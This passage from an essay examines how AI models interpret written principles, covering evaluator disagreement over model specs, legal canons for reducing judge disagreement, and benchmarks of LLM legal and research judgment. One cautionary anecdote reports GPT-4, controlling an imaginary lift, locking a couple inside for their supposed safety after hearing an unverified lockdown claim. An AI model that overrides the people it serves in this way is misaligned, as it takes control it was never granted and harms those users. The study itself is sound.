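One user asked for a home-school science course that left out evolution and climate change, and the model supplied one. o3 approved because the course contained no falsehoods, while Claude objected that leaving out established theories breaks the Spec's requirement of factual accuracy. Another user asked how banks score loan applications, and the model gave a simplified example. Claude accepted the answer as educational, but o3 called it financial advice that needed a disclaimer. In each case, both evaluators had the same rule but disagreed about whether it applied.

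Zhang and colleagues designed the requests to be difficult, so these figures don't show how often the Spec fails in everyday use. They also didn't have a panel of people read the same cases, so we don't know whether trained readers would have agreed more.

### Rules for reading rules

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) borrows two of the methods courts use to deal with ambiguous rules. It begins with a cautionary example in which GPT-4 ran an imaginary lift under Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. A passenger told GPT-4 that the city was in lockdown because of a deadly virus. When a couple asked for the lobby, it locked them in for their own safety. This arguably obeyed the First Law, which forbids a robot to let people come to harm through inaction.

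In the main study, five open models judged whether answers in real conversations complied with 56 rules from the constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in 2023. For 20 of the rules, the models disagreed in more than half of the conversations. For two of those, they disagreed in more than 85%. One of the two required a response to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit".

They measured disagreement by entropy. If a share *p* of the judges says that an answer complies and the rest say that it doesn't, the entropy is

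*D* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

Unanimity gives 0, a four-to-one split gives 0.72, and an even split gives 1.

Lawyers read statutes using general principles called canons of interpretation. He and colleagues wrote 12 instructions modelled on these canons, such as to keep narrowly to the text or to read it broadly for its purpose. Giving all five models the same instruction usually reduced disagreement, but the size of the reduction depended on the rule, and for some rules only a few of the canons had an effect. Kant would have predicted this, because a canon is a further rule about how to apply rules, and the models had to apply it too.

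Rewriting the rules worked better. One model judged compliance under each of the 12 canons in turn, while another revised the wording to bring the 12 verdicts together. Average entropy on 5,000 new conversations fell sharply:

| Original rule: a response must… | Entropy | Revised rule: a response must… | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | 0.265 | not promote or condone them | 0.027 |
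| minimize overall threats to humanity | 0.413 | prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.033 |

Most of the seven people who compared the versions saw no substantial change in meaning. But the first revision changes what the rule requires. A soup recipe doesn't oppose torture, so on a literal reading it breaks the original rule, but it clearly complies with the revised one. Much of the original disagreement may have been about whether the rule applied to responses unrelated to torture.

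Agreement is also a different goal from accuracy. A rule stating that every response complies would have zero entropy. He and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't guarantee the interpretation the rule's author intended, and that lawmakers sometimes leave a rule vague on purpose so that it can adapt to circumstances they can't foresee.

### Written principles that ask for judgment

The leading developers have since moved towards openly relying on judgment. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic generally prefers cultivating good values and judgment to imposing strict rules. It keeps a short list of absolute prohibitions, such as helping to create biological weapons, for cases where a mistake would do so much harm that predictability matters more than flexibility. Elsewhere it explains its reasons so that Claude can work out what to do in situations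 the constitution doesn't describe.

The constitution also includes a rule for interpreting it. Where the text is unclear, Claude should choose the interpretation that makes the document most coherent, considering its wording, its explanations and Anthropic's broader intentions. This sensible rule also takes judgment to apply.

In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. OpenAI explained in "An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI" that more capable models need judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. Models should treat a user's instructions as ordinarily the clearest signal of what the user wants, within firm boundaries and subject to human oversight. OpenAI also dropped much of its detailed guidance on style.

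Zhang and colleagues had recommended clearer definitions and more examples. Both companies still draw firm lines, but for most decisions they now rely on training to supply what the text leaves out. This training gives a model practice, which is how Kant thought people acquire judgment. But the document then specifies less of the behaviour, so anyone who wants to know how a model interprets "faithfulness" has to test the model. The results so far are uneven. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what its user wanted. This is one commentator's assessment, but it concerns the ability that the new Spec relies on.

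### Precedent and sympathy

Legal formalists since Jeremy Bentham have dreamed of removing human subjectivity from judging, as Coan and Surden (2025) recount. Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, tested whether a language model would be the judge they hoped for. They repeated an experiment in which 31 US federal judges had decided a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case. The experiment varied two things independently:

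| | Lower court followed precedent | Lower court departed from precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Sympathetic defendant | Version 1 | Version 2 |
| Unsympathetic defendant | Version 3 | Version 4 |

Comparing the columns shows how much precedent affects the rulings, and comparing the rows shows how much sympathy does. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's rulings, and sympathy did not. The judges showed the opposite pattern, while law students in the same experiment resembled the model. Posner and Saran tried to make GPT-4o behave more like the judges, for instance by telling it to consider sympathy or to predict how a panel would rule, but it kept dismissing sympathy as legally irrelevant.

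Norton and Rapoport, a US bankruptcy judge and a law professor, quote the paper's interpretation that "the apparent weakness of human judges is actually a strength". Judges can depart from a rule when it would produce a bad result. Posner and Saran add that a model that decides like a student must be a worse judge than a professional, unless students are better judges than professionals. But students could be worse judges for many reasons unrelated to sympathy.

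The experiment can't show which pattern reflects better judgment, because that depends on whether sympathy is a permitted consideration. If the law excludes a defendant's likeability from the appeal, GPT-4o respected the exclusion and the judges did not. If a court may soften a harsh rule, the model missed something it should have weighed. Posner and Saran accept that the answer may depend more on old disputes in legal philosophy than on progress in AI. The human sample is also small, with about eight judges for each version.

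*Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) reports a larger test that bears more directly on specification. Its six experiments, with about 50,000 decisions, compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges. People balanced the legal rule against the justice of the particular case. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and disregarded the law when told to decide by justice. They were somewhat less rigid when asked to consider sympathy or to predict a judge's decision, but still far more rigid than people.

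An instruction could therefore switch a consideration on or off without producing a sensible balance. The bank's rule about religion only requires switching a consideration off, although a model that leaves justice out of its rulings when told to might still let an applicant's first name influence a loan. The discretionary band requires balancing. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

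### Judging research proposals

Law at least provides a text to apply, but researchers choosing what to study often have none. *TastyBench* defines "research taste" as the intuition and good judgment that guide open-ended decisions with no obvious way to find the right answer. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models have it for AI safety research. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored 135 proposals that Claude Opus 4.6 had written in answer to 45 questions. They first scored alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

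At first, researchers' preferences matched those of colleagues they had not spoken to only 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. After discussion, the figure was 68% for preferences in which the researcher was strongly confident. Baig and colleagues then kept only the 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points out of five. They estimate that other researchers agree with the labels on these pairs 77% of the time.

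Claude Fable 5 scored highest, at 60%. Every other model scored within the range of chance, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best on general tests of AI agents. With 92 pairs, the margin of error is about 10 points either way, so the ranking of models is unreliable, but the gap between Fable 5 and the researchers is larger than that margin.

The models failed partly because they did not ignore what they were told to ignore. The scoring guide asked readers not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it. Fable 5 chose correctly in 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different questions. Its overall score implies that it was right in only about a quarter of the other 18, where both proposals answered the same question. The models' explanations suggest that the question often determined their choice in those pairs. Deleting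 the question from the prompt raised the models' accuracy on those pairs by 17 points, so withholding it worked better than telling the models not to focus on it. Baig and colleagues also found that reversing the order of two proposals moved a model's stated probability by up to 25 points.

### When experts disagree

A score for agreement with experts means something only if the experts are tracking something. Suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better, and that every researcher picks it with probability *p*, making mistakes independently. Two researchers then agree with probability

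*p*² + (1 − *p*)².

Agreement of 77% implies that *p* is about 0.87, so even a perfect judge would match the labels on the final 92 pairs only 87% of the time. Fable 5's 60% would mean that it picks the better proposal about 64% of the time. On the same assumptions, agreement of 53% implies that *p* is about 0.62, so a perfect judge would match the researchers' first impressions only 62% of the time, and the test would hardly distinguish an excellent judge from a mediocre one.

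Mistakes may not be independent, though. Researchers who trained in the same programmes may follow the same fashions, and their agreement would then overstate their accuracy. The researchers also had only about 10 minutes for each proposal, including discussion. Baig and colleagues kept the pairs on which someone felt sure and the scores were far apart, which made the labels more reliable but left out close calls, where judgment may matter most.

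Other tests use a different standard. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) takes decisions from real research and engineering tasks and, as *DesignTaste* (2026) describes it, asks models to choose without knowing what happened next. It counts an answer only if the model gives it again when the two options are swapped, so random guessing would score about 25%. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 proposals by AI agents with what researchers in the same area went on to study, and finds that the agents fall well short. Because a proposal that nobody else pursued may be ahead of its time, the study also has experts review such proposals without knowing their source.

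Outcomes are a better standard than opinion when they arrive soon and luck plays a small part. Neither condition holds for a ten-year research programme. When experts disagree because they value different things, for example by weighing law and justice differently, there may be no better answer for *p* to measure. A tester can still check whether a model gives the same answer when irrelevant details change, and whether it can defend its choice with reasons that experts on the other side recognise as relevant.

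Neither standard would protect the bank's applicants from religious discrimination. If religion predicts repayment, a model that uses it will score higher on a test based on repayment. If the loan officers who label the cases favour one religion, a model that also favours it will match their labels more often. The bank would still have to run its counterfactual pairs, even if the model's judgment appeared good.
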